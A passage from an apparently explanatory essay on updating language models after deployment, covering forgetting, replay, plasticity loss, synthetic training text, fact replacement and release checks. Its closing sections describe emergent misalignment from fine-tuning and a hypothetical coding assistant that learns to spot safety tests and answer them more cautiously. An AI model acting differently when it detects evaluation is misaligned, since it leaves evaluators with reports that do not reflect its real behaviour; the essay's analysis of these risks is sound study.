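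The learning rate mattered more. Öncel and colleagues tried nine rates on Gemma, and its news score peaked at 0.00003. At ten times that rate, the news score fell below its starting value, while the average on the standard tests rose from 0.46 to 0.52. Most of that rise came from two tests on which Gemma had started very low. A loop that picked its learning rate by general test scores alone would have chosen a setting that made the model worse on news.

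LoRA was almost as good as training all the weights when the added tables were large enough. On later events, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 0.484 to 0.540 with full training, to 0.525 with LoRA tables of 128 columns, and to 0.534 with tables of 256 columns. LoRA saved memory but no time. An operator can also easily undo a LoRA update by removing the added tables. The comparison may not hold everywhere, because *Forgetting in Language Models* found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning.

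### Whether new knowledge survives fine-tuning

After continued pretraining, a company still has to turn the model into an assistant. Öncel and colleagues put the original and updated versions of two models through the same fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO). On true/false questions about later events, OLMo2-7B scored 52% after fine-tuning without the web update and 57% with it. After DPO, the scores were 52% and 59%. Llama 3.1 8B also kept its gains through fine-tuning. DPO then lowered its score slightly, within the variation between repeat runs.

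So later training does not wipe out what the model learned from the web. But when the web training comes first, every update to the underlying model means repeating the fine-tuning, the preference training and the tests that follow. Öncel and colleagues did not try updating a finished assistant directly, which would be quicker but might disturb its behaviour.

### Learning events or getting better at questions

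A model can score higher on questions about later events without having learned about those events. Öncel and colleagues also wrote questions about pages published after their last training page, so the models could not have read about the events. Scores on these questions still rose by 0.028 on average, about two thirds of the gain on the main set. Much of the improvement must therefore come from something more general, such as more recent background knowledge or a better grasp of the question format.

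In another experiment that supports the same conclusion, they updated Llama 3.2 3B with pages from only the first half of 2024, and its score on events from the first half of 2025 rose from 0.507 to 0.566. Two more updates, the last with pages from 2025, raised it to 0.589. Nearly three quarters of the total gain came before the model was trained on any text from 2025.

They also found similar gains on questions drawn from articles in the training data and questions from other articles, which they take as reassurance that the models did not simply memorise pages. This is less reassuring for an update loop, because it suggests that training on an article once gives little extra help in answering questions about it.

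The multiple-choice results are better evidence of new knowledge. Across the six models, accuracy on these questions rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points for events after the cutoff and only 0.5 points for earlier ones. A general improvement in answering questions should have raised accuracy on both. The true/false results lack this pattern, since accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points for later events and 5.4 for earlier ones. The models probably did learn some of what happened after their cutoffs, but less than the headline scores suggest.

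### Answers gained and answers lost

For every 100 true/false questions about later events, the update to OLMo2-7B turned about 25 from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 12. On earlier events it fixed 26 and broke 9. (The paper also lists overall accuracy, where the gain on earlier events is 7 points and not 17. It doesn't explain the difference, which may mean that the figures describe different versions of the model.)

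Öncel and colleagues pooled 191 such pairs from all their models and settings and fitted a straight line:

forgetting = 0.60 × acquisition + 0.025

Both quantities are shares of all the questions. According to the line, an update that fixes 10% of answers would break 8.5%, for a net gain of 1.5 points, and one that fixes 20% would break 14.5%, for a net gain of 5.5. An update has to fix more than 6.25% of answers to produce a net gain. OLMo2-7B fixed 25.3% and broke less than the 17.7% the line predicts.

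The researchers attribute the forgetting to facts sharing weights, which means that storing a new fact can disturb others. Higher learning rates made the model learn more new facts and forget more old ones, which fits this explanation.

Guessing would also produce a link, though. Suppose a model knows nothing about 40% of the true/false questions and guesses again after the update. By chance, 10% of all its answers will go from wrong to right and another 10% from right to wrong, without any change in what it knows. OLMo2-7B started at 54% on later events, barely above chance, so it was probably guessing often. On multiple-choice questions, where guesses are less likely to be right, its update changed 11.8% of answers from wrong to right and 6.0% from right to wrong. Asking each question several times in different words would help distinguish lost knowledge from changed guesses.

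### Why one study found forgetting and the other did not

Li and colleagues found serious forgetting without replay, but Öncel and colleagues, who also used no replay, found no net forgetting. Their explanation is that most URLs in a new crawl are old ones, so training on it automatically replays old pages.

That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the TiC-LM models weren't safe even though their crawls also repeated old pages. According to Common Crawl, 69% of the pages in its January 2020 crawl had addresses it had already collected. The share was 47% at the end of 2020 and 68% in the summer of 2021. *CCAligned* (2019) kept one copy of each address from 68 snapshots, which reduced 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion.

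A crawler that revisits a web address may find new content, but it often finds the same content as before. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that the crawler revisited many addresses where nothing had changed. In *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers removed the older page from each pair of near-duplicates, and fewer than 20% of the pages from around 2020 remained. Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month, so their data still repeated content across months, but their models forgot despite this natural replay.

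Natural replay may still protect a model's knowledge of recent years. Paris and colleagues modelled the overlap between web crawls and found that the share of domains that reappear falls as the crawls get further apart, towards a floor of about 40%. Individual pages probably disappear faster than whole domains. If so, new crawls would repeat much more of the text from two years ago than of the text from ten years ago. Öncel and colleagues asked about events no earlier than 2020, while TiC-LM tested text going back to 2013. In TiC-LM's models without replay, forgetting was greatest after several years of updates.

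The size of the updates varied widely. The TiC-LM models trained on three times as many tokens during the updates as in their initial training, whereas Gemma's update added 6 billion tokens to about 2 trillion, or 0.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's added 0.04%. Learning rates were often lower than in TiC-LM too. OLMo2-7B's was 0.000001, a hundredth of the maximum that worked best in TiC-LM. A short update at a low learning rate can overwrite little of what a model has already learned.

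The studies also measured different things. Perplexity on old web pages rises when a model gets worse at predicting the style and layout of the time, even if it retains the facts. Li and colleagues separately measured how well their models predicted proper nouns in Wikipedia passages that had not changed. Without replay, perplexity on passages from before the latest update was 2.6% above the reference, compared with 8.5% for old web text in general. Established facts stay on the web, so they also appear in later crawls. Regret compares a model with one trained on all the data, while Öncel and colleagues compared each model with an earlier version of itself, so a model can improve on old questions and still do worse on them than a fully retrained one.

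Repeated pages therefore explain at most part of the difference, and the small size of the updates may matter more. Researchers could test this by updating two copies of the same model on equal amounts of text, one with repeated pages and one without. Li and colleagues came closest to this test when they removed duplicates across months, but their results were mixed and those runs included deliberate replay.

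### After many updates

A model that is updated repeatedly for years faces problems that don't show up after a single update. The results of the three updates to Llama 3.2 3B are encouraging but limited. The model scored 0.536 on events from 2020 to 2023 before the first update and 0.535 after the third. On later events, the final model did about as well as one trained on all the text in a single run.

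Sequences of narrower updates go much worse without replay, which mixes old data into each update. *Adapting language models with continual learning for temporal drifts* (2026), by Carta, Passaro and a colleague, updated the old model GPT-2 on successive versions of Wikipedia and found that replaying a selected part of the old data limited forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) taught a model six small collections of facts in turn. After the five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of its recall of the first collection without replay, and 84.8% when old sentences made up half of each update. With replay, however, it learned each new collection less well, and its recall across all six averaged 31%, about half of what it achieved when it learned them together.

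A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. Dohare and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with long sequences of tasks made from images of handwritten digits. Smaller networks lost plasticity sooner. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights.

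They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on Vietnamese, which the original never saw, and measured how quickly its predictions improved. The smallest models became slower at learning Vietnamese after the first cycle. A model with 83 million weights became slower only after the seventh, and the largest improved by more than 1.5% before it declined. The slowdown was small, but it eventually appeared at every model size.

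The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline starts:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where P is the number of weights, leaving out the table that represents the vocabulary, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. The formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so larger models postpone the problem without escaping it. These figures extrapolate far beyond the models in the experiment. They roughly agree with *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), in which a model with 1 billion weights began to respond worse to fine-tuning after 2.5 trillion tokens, while one with 7 billion showed no such effect up to 3 trillion.

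The decline also appeared when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues mixed all eight languages from the start, so it does not depend on switching between tasks. In an update loop, the original training matters far more than the updates, because ten years of monthly updates with 6 billion tokens each would add only 720 billion tokens, while developers already train small models well past the predicted limits. Llama 3.2 1B was trained on 9 trillion tokens, roughly five times the formula's limit for its size, and was the only one of the six models to get worse on later events.

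The other five models fit this pattern less neatly. Models originally trained on more tokens per weight generally gained less, but Llama 3.1 8B gained less than its ratio would suggest, and with only six models the correlation could be due to chance. The models that gained most may also have done so partly because they started lower. On later events, OLMo2-7B rose from about 0.50 to 0.58 after its update, while Llama 3.1 8B was already at 0.56 before any update.

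Developers can prepare a model for later learning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. With stronger decay, some models performed worse after pretraining but better after fine-tuning. A developer who picks the pretrained model with the lowest perplexity may therefore pick one that is harder to update. *FIRE* (2026) tests a repair for models that have already lost plasticity, the ability to learn from new data. The repair partly resets the weights before continued pretraining, and it worked well even after long initial training. Resetting all the weights did not work well because the model lost too much of what it knew.

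### Settings that people chose

No model in these experiments had more than 8 billion weights, and the long sequences of updates used models with 3 billion or fewer. Larger models may forget a little less. Without replay, backward regret in TiC-LM was 0.079 for models with 1 billion weights and 0.072 for those with 3 billion. Nobody has published a comparable series of updates for a model as large as those leading companies sell.

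People also chose the replay ratios, quality thresholds and learning rates, and TiC-LM shows how hard it would be to automate those choices. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on only the first ten months, because a real operator wouldn't have data from later months. In those months, maximum learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.00005 both gave a backward regret, a measure of forgetting, of 0.002. They chose the higher rate because it learned new text slightly better. Over all 113 updates, backward regret grew to 0.072 at the higher rate and 0.062 at the lower one. If an automatic system had chosen its settings from the first ten months of results, the results would have shown almost no forgetting and given no reason to add replay.

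## Turning documents into knowledge the model can use

Training on raw pages updates a model's general knowledge but teaches it surprisingly little about any one page. To teach the model a particular new fact, the loop has to do more than train on the raw page containing it, and most methods start by rewriting that page.

### Reciting a fact and using it

Suppose tabkit's changelog records in a single line that `open_table` replaces `load`. A model can learn to complete that line perfectly and still write `load` in a script, because a script looks nothing like a changelog.

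Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. Models that saw each person's biography in only one wording could reproduce the text but failed nearly all questions about the people, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people in the set. Models trained on several rewordings of each biography could answer the questions. Other researchers found a related failure, the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

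Thousands of pages state a well-known fact in different ways, but a new fact may appear on only one. When researchers at MIT fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a short Wikipedia passage and then asked questions about the passage without showing it, the model's accuracy rose only from 32.7% to 33.5%.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training text

The MIT result was the starting point for SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. Software uses LoRA to fine-tune the model on the passage and the self-edit, then tests it with questions about the passage. The score on those questions is the model's reward for writing that self-edit.

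The researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the model to write better self-edits. In each round, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The researchers tried each self-edit three times, kept the best of every five, and fine-tuned the model to write more like those. Each round required 750 trial updates of 30 to 45 seconds each, which took about six hours on two H100 chips. They ran two rounds and then tested the model on new passages, one at a time.

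| Training text | Accuracy without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% |
| Passage and self-edit, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| Passage and self-edit, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

A small model learned to write training text for itself that worked about as well as text from a much stronger model. But the choice of instruction mattered at least as much as the reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 49.4% when asked to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing its implications. The best result, 55.6%, came from adding reinforcement learning to that instruction, which a person had thought of.

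SEAL also needs questions with known answers to calculate its rewards. People wrote the questions for this experiment, but new web pages don't usually come with any. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the page is still in its context. People would no longer have to write them, but this would bring back the weakness of ALAS, where the same pipeline wrote both the training material and the test.

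The researchers also applied eight self-edits in a row and retested the model on the earlier passages after each. Accuracy on those passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. Jyo Pari, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat (*Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*) that reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. That may not help SEAL much in its present form, because it uses reinforcement learning to write better self-edits but stores the facts through ordinary fine-tuning.

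In an earlier interview for VentureBeat's *Beyond static AI*, Pari advised companies to be selective about what they put into the weights permanently. An update loop is meant to teach the model facts that keep changing, but the article adds that such facts can stay in an outside store that the model consults.

### Expanding a few documents into a large corpus

A simpler approach is to write far more text about each document. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving a language model seven fixed instructions, partly inspired by research on how people study. The instructions are to explain a passage's key concepts, draw a mind map, list implications, write probing questions with answers, invent a case study, stage a discussion between two readers, and explain the passage as a teacher would. Each instruction produces a seventh of the text, and the model then trains on all of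 it.

The researchers used 200 of the Wikipedia passages from the SEAL experiments and the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. They had the model generate up to 3,200 pieces of text per passage, for a total of 120 million tokens, about 4,000 times as many as in the original passages. They gave the competing methods the same number of tokens.

| Method | Accuracy without the passages |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.3% |
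| SEAL | 74.2% |
| Rephrasing only | 86.9% |
| Questions and answers only | 89.6% |
| Active Reading (the model devises study strategies for each document) | 90.3% |
| SPA | 91.3% |

An untrained copy of the model scored 91.4% with the passage in its input, so on this test training worked as well as supplying the passage directly. SEAL's original experiment used only five self-edits per passage. Its first published score for 200 passages was 43.8%, and Tang and colleagues report 58.2% for five samples per passage, so the number of samples explains much of the difference.

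SEAL did better than SPA when there was little text, but it improved less as more was added. Its self-edits had become repetitive. A compression program could shrink them to about a nineteenth of their size, while SPA's text shrank only to between a quarter and a fifth. Rewarding the single best self-edit for each passage had probably taught the model one good style, and more examples in the same style eventually add little. Variety helped within SPA too. With 22 million tokens, SPA reached 87.7% using all seven instructions and 85.5% using only the best one.

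These results overstate how well an update loop would work. The answer to each test question is a phrase from a passage of about 150 tokens, and 3,200 pieces of text probably cover nearly everything anyone could ask about that passage. On 265 much longer documents, 455 million tokens of SPA text raised Llama 3 8B's score only from 39.3% to 57.0%. The gain was larger on questions that combine several articles, where 15 million tokens about 609 articles raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 60.9% to 86.6%.

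The volume also limits how many pages a loop can treat this way. SPA's best score took 600,000 tokens per passage. TiC-LM's monthly updates used about 2.9 billion tokens, which would cover roughly 4,800 passages at that rate, or 26,000 at the rate of the 22-million-token run. Either number is a tiny share of a monthly crawl, so the loop needs a way to choose pages. An error on a chosen page does a lot of damage, because SPA instructs the writing model to keep strictly to the source. If a page gives the wrong name for `open_table`, the model being trained will read that name in thousands of different sentences.

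### A metal that melts when it gets cold

SEAL and SPA were mostly tested with questions about what a passage states. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, also tested whether a model could reason with a new fact and whether it retained that fact after learning others.

They invented facts so that no model could have known them. Most of these facts contradict ordinary knowledge. One is "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They wrote five types of questions for each fact.

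| Type | What the question asks | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How Zorvathine changes phase | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C | It melts |
| Application | How to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How its response to cooling differs from an ordinary metal's | It would melt |

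To answer the composition question, a model must also know that liquid nitrogen is far colder than −10 °C. A model that replies only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C has stated the fact without answering the question. That reply counts as correct only under lenient grading, so the gap between the lenient and strict scores shows how often a model can recite a fact but fails to use it.

The researchers compared two kinds of training text. The first repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The second had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence in an everyday situation, and a contrast with the common belief. After learning one fact from repeated statements, the Qwen3 models scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

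Training on the repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 brought no consistent improvement on the harder questions. But training on 24 different rewordings and recall questions, with no worked applications, cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. So the varied text doesn't have to include the conclusions the model will later need to draw. For tabkit, that would mean a loop could teach the model `open_table` without covering every script that calls it.

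#### What twenty facts do to each other

O'Neill and colleagues then taught Qwen3-4B twenty facts, one at a time. They trained a LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next, without replaying earlier training data. After the last fact, they tested the model on the first nineteen. Under strict grading, it answered 1% of the questions correctly when it had learned every fact from repeated statements, and 46% when it had learned them from varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

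They also tried distillation, training the model to match the predictions of a copy that has the fact in its prompt. The model retained 13% when the copy wrote the practice answers and 27% or 31% when the model wrote its own, depending on how they measured the mismatch between predictions. A variant of LoRA that keeps successive updates from overlapping made no clear difference.

The researchers tested whether a fact lasts because the model learned it well in the first place. They taught the model one fact and then ten others, and varied the training text for the first fact and the later ten separately.

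| Text for the first fact | Text for the ten later facts | Strict accuracy on the first fact |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | Repeated statements | 9.0% |
| Varied examples | Repeated statements | 7.8% |
| Repeated statement | Varied examples | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | Varied examples | 44.2% |

Changing the later text made a difference of about 38 points, while changing the text for the first fact made no clear difference. Training on well-prepared text therefore doesn't protect a fact from later training on badly prepared text, so a learning loop has to keep preparing its material carefully. Part of the effect may come from the size of the updates, since training on one repeated sentence changes the weights more than the same number of steps on varied sentences. The experiment didn't control for this.

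#### Forgotten, or just out of reach

A fact that the model no longer gives as an answer may still be in its weights. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log probability of a plain statement of each fact. In 54 cases in the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about an earlier fact, yet a median of 69% of the original gain in log probability remained. Coincidentally, about 69% of the wrong answers contained content from a fact that the model had learned later. For example, when asked about Zorvathine, it might give details of a more recent invention.

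This suggests that new facts mostly make old ones harder to retrieve rather than erasing them. I find the evidence suggestive at best. After twenty rounds of training on odd declarative sentences, a model may assign a higher probability to all such sentences, and the researchers didn't show that anyone could recover the lost answers.

#### How far 46% is from good

The original model scored 91% under lenient grading with the relevant fact in its prompt, and 4% without it. Under strict grading, the model that had already learned all twenty facts from varied examples scored about 46% on application and composition questions about earlier facts from its weights alone, and 77% with the relevant fact in its prompt. Comparing the 46% with the 77% is fairer than comparing it with the 91%, which came from lenient grading.

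The twenty updates also made the model worse in general. Average accuracy on 100 questions testing mathematics, general knowledge and following a format fell from 81% to 62%, even with varied examples, which is too large a loss for twenty facts. A real loop would train on many facts together, use a lower learning rate and mix in older text, so this result is better evidence of the risk of writing facts one by one than of what monthly updates would do.

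### Why replacing a fact is harder than adding one

Zorvathine contradicts what a model has learned about metals but is itself new to the model, whereas most changes that matter to an update loop also require the model to replace an old answer.

If an outdated model completing a line of a script gives the old function name `load` a probability of 0.95 and its replacement `open_table` 0.001, training has to shift the ratio between them by a factor of 950 to make them equally likely. The new function `stream` may have no established name to displace. If it also starts at 0.001 and the most likely wrong name has a probability of 0.05, a factor of 50 is enough. These numbers are made up, but the same difficulty arises in every kind of text where the old name used to be right.

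For *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 and GPT-J models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. Some of the later sets contained entirely new facts, such as the mother tongue of an invented person, while others contradicted existing facts. The models largely retained the first 2,000 facts after learning new ones, but learning contradictions badly damaged their memory of those facts, including ones unrelated to the change. Ordinary fine-tuning also needed twice as many passes to learn the contradictions as the new facts.

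These are old, small models, and later results are less alarming. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports how often a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model still gave the outdated answer to reworded questions after a single update. With LoRA, it did so in 4% to 10% of cases, depending on the dataset. The paper's own method, designed to resolve such conflicts, reduced this to about 2% or less.

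*MMKU-Bench* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, offers evidence in the other direction. It found that training on changed facts generally worked better than training on wholly unknown ones, perhaps because the models had already learned about the people and things involved. When the new facts were supplied in the input instead, models did better with the unknown ones. Both findings can be right, because Clemente and colleagues were mainly concerned with damage to other facts, and a model can learn a replacement easily while losing something else.

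The choice of test facts probably matters as well. Many experiments change something true into something false. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) found that changing Germany's capital from Berlin to Paris only partly overwrote the original fact. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) argues that such edits conflict with everything else the model knows. If researchers move a European country to Oceania, the model still associates it with European football. Real changes are easier to learn because related facts change to match. After tabkit's version 3, new tutorials, error messages and example projects will all use `open_table`.

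But the model has to connect a new fact to its consequences. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) cites earlier research finding that edited facts often fail to carry through to questions that take several steps. A model might correctly name the function that replaced `load` but fail to explain why an old script that calls `load` crashes.

It may also be better to keep an old fact alongside the new one than to overwrite it. Clemente and colleagues point out that people who learned that Pluto was no longer a planet still remember that it used to be one, and why that changed. For tabkit, the training text should therefore say which version each name belongs to, and a page that gives only the new name is poor material even if it is correct. A loop could also treat contradictions separately, since Clemente and colleagues found that simple classifiers, using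 measurements from inside the model, could usually distinguish statements that were new to it, already familiar, or in conflict with what it had learned.

### Eight methods on real changes

Most of this evidence comes from invented facts. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) used real ones to test eight methods in the same way on Qwen3-8B. The researchers compared four copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and extracted facts that had changed from each copy to the next. At each of three steps, they gave every method 500 changed facts or the matching articles, then tested it on 50 changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same throughout.

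| Family | Methods | What an update changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | GEPA, ACE | Instructions or notes that the model reads before each question |
| Supervised training | Ordinary fine-tuning, SDFT | The weights, from given answers (SDFT also holds the model close to its previous version) |
| Reinforcement learning | GRPO, SDPO | The weights, from scores or preferences for the model's own answers |
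| Context compression | Cartridges, In-place TTT | A compact memory of the documents, or temporary weights that last for one input |

In the main results, GEPA did best on changed facts, scoring 0.18 at the first step and 0.24 at the third, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO gained a modest 1.6 points on average on changed facts without lowering its scores on other facts. Context compression made hardly any difference. Taken at face value, these results show a steep trade-off between learning changed facts and retaining unchanged ones.

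The paper's appendix undermines that interpretation. Many of the "changes" were only edits to Wikipedia's formatting or the order of a list. For one question, about the city twinned with São Paulo, the expected answer was "Buenos Aires", although a city can have many twins. The researchers therefore removed doubtful items, rewrote the questions and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. In this cleaner test, SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts, and neither it nor ordinary fine-tuning learned the changed ones. Only GRPO and SDPO improved, to about 0.22 at the last step, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. On 50 questions, that difference amounts to two or three answers, and it comes from a single run.

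The clearest result is that almost nothing worked, but I doubt we can conclude much from this about what training can do, because the training was so light. Each weight update was a single pass over 500 short question-and-answer pairs, about sixteen steps, without the rewording that was decisive for O'Neill and for Tang. The paper also doesn't state whether the 50 test facts were among the 500 training facts. If they weren't, the fine-tuned models had no chance to learn most of the answers.

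The paper's other tests also suggest that the best method depends on the kind of change. When the model learned tool use, finance and biology in turn, GEPA's finance score rose by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all of that gain once the model moved on to biology. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three. In predicting share prices from company reports, where luck decides many of the outcomes, GRPO got worse and SDFT improved on later years. Keeping a model close to its previous version helps it accumulate skills, but makes it harder to correct what the previous version got wrong.

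### New facts and invented answers

Teaching a model new facts might also make it more willing to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by fine-tuning a model on questions with answers and varying the share of answers it didn't already know. The model learned the unfamiliar answers more slowly. Once it had learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including ones it could previously answer. A likely reason is that training on each unfamiliar answer rewards the model for confidently stating what is, given its existing knowledge, a guess.

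Later work mostly supports the concern. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet and colleagues found that a model starts giving confident false answers at the same time as it acquires real knowledge, and that fine-tuning on new facts quickly corrupts its knowledge of old ones. In O'Neill and colleagues' repeated-statement runs, the model made a similar kind of error when it gave wrong answers borrowed from later facts. None of these experiments resembles a large monthly update with replay, so the size of the risk in such an update is unknown.

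This harm matters most for methods that train on questions and answers, as ALAS does and SPA does in part. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping the training early avoided most of the harm, because the model had by then learned few of the unfamiliar answers. Stopping early works well for a company that only wants a better-behaved assistant, but it is harder to use in an update loop, where the purpose of the training is to teach the model those unfamiliar answers.

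## Checking each update, and the work left to people

Any of these training methods can make a model worse, so an update loop needs a release check, a test that the new version must pass before it replaces the current one. The check must show that the new version has learned the new facts, still knows the old ones, has kept its general abilities and still behaves safely.

### What a release check has to measure

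Old facts and general abilities are easier to test, because most of the right answers stay the same from month to month. A developer can write the questions once, have people verify the answers, and reuse them for years. But the test has to be large. Suppose an update turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. The standard error of the net change is then about √(0.1/*n*), where *n* is the number of questions. That is 4.5 percentage points with 50 questions (the size of ALAS's Python test), one point with 1,000, and half a point with 4,000. A developer therefore needs roughly 4,000 questions to distinguish a one-point loss from chance.

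Safety tests have to find rarer failures. If an updated model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 prompts of a certain kind, a test with 300 such prompts has a 74% chance of missing the problem. With 3,000 prompts, the chance falls to 5%. Running that many prompts takes little compute, but another model usually has to grade the answers, and it also makes mistakes.

New facts are the hardest part. The questions have to be new for every update, and somebody or something has to know the answers.

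### How a false fact can pass

ALAS takes its test questions from the same sources as its training examples, so the tests measure only whether the model has learned what the pages claim. If 10% of the claims are false, and the model learns 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones, it will score 90%, but only 81% of its answers will be true.

A 2024 hoax shows how this could happen. A group of scientists posted findings online about "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly linked to computer use. They had invented the disease, the authors and the funders, which included the "University of Fellowship of the Ring" (Gavi, *The fake disease that fooled the internet*). AI chatbots soon presented the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Three researchers in India also cited the findings as genuine in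 Cureus, a peer-reviewed medical journal, which later retracted their paper (*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*).

Now imagine that a loop like ALAS had been updating a medical model before the retraction.

1. The crawler collects the hoax papers, and the quality filter keeps them because they read like medical research.
2. The loop accepts a claim only if two sources support it. The Cureus paper counts as the second source, although its authors relied on the first.
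3. A language model uses these pages to write training examples about bixonimania and a test question about which part of the body it affects.
4. The current model answers that it knows of no such disease, and the grader marks this wrong. The updated model answers "the eyes", and the grader marks this right.
5. One extra correct answer out of 50 is enough for ALAS to promote a new version, so the false fact alone can get the update released.

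The model with the better answer gets the lower score. When the journal retracts the paper, the operator can find the affected training examples because ALAS records the source of each one. But deleting them doesn't remove the claim from the weights, so the operator would have to retrain the model from an earlier version.

A careful reader would have spotted this hoax from the funder's name, and a strong language model might too if told to look for such signs. An ordinary mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose, would come with no such clue.

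### Tests whose answers come from somewhere else

Atreja recognises the problem and calls for independently written exams. These help only if the people writing them didn't get the answers from the same pages the model learned from. The most useful tests rely on something that an error on the web can't affect. Running a program is the clearest example, and some other fields have a partial equivalent.

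| Field | Independent check | When it is available | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Run the code | Within minutes | Whether the program is well designed |
| Sport and elections | Official results | Hours to weeks after the event | Why it turned out that way |
| Economic statistics | Published figures and later revisions | Weeks to years | What caused the change |
| Law | The official text in force | Often the same day | How courts will interpret it |
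| Medicine | Regulators' registers, new trials | Days for an approval, years for a trial | What suits a particular patient |
| Politics and culture | Often none | – | Most of what people disagree about |

Checks that depend on later events usually come too late to help decide whether to release an update, but they can still show that a released version was wrong. A loop could store its questions about a wildfire, wait a month for the injury count to settle, and then grade the answers again. Doing this for many subjects would also show which websites tend to be wrong early on, so the loop could give them less weight.

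Official registers are reliable enough that a loop should train on them. But they cover narrow facts, such as whether a regulator has approved a drug, and people ask about much more.

Where no automatic check exists, people can verify a sample. In the earlier example, the model scored 90% on its own test when only 81% of its answers were true. If people checked 400 answers against sources that the loop had not used, the standard error would be about two points, so they would easily notice a nine-point gap. At five minutes per answer, checking would take about 33 hours per update. A company that updates its model monthly could manage that, but the loop would still need people.

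### Updates that change behaviour

An update meant to add knowledge can change how a model behaves. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites earlier research that produced this effect by training models on incorrect advice, and even on harmless or unrelated text. It also criticises the usual practice of reporting one overall rate of bad answers. Two updated models could each give bad answers 5% of the time, one by flattering its users and the other by recommending dangerous treatments. A release check therefore needs a separate score for each kind of behaviour.

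Screening the training text is not enough to prevent this. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. One reason, suggested by Clarke and colleagues' dilution experiments, is that an example's effect can depend on the other examples in the training set. A filter that judges each page separately would miss this.

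Unwanted behaviour can also come from the model that writes the training text. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits, including confusion about dates, that Google's Gemini acquired during fine-tuning on examples written by another model. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the confusion, but deleting those prompts from the training set did not. This is a concern for update methods like ALAS and SPA, which rely on an existing model to write most of the training text. If that model tends to assume that it is still 2025, the updated model may learn to do the same, even if every fact in the text is correct.

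### Whether safety evaluations expire

Evaluators normally test a model with fixed weights, and their results hold as long as those weights are in use. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this approach fails if a model keeps learning.

The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that trains on its users' reactions. Security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal usually have honest reasons, so it learns to refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise prompts that resemble a safety test and answer them more cautiously. After six months, the evaluators' report covers a version that is no longer in use. CodeBot's learned tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights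 as everything else, so new learning can overwrite it.

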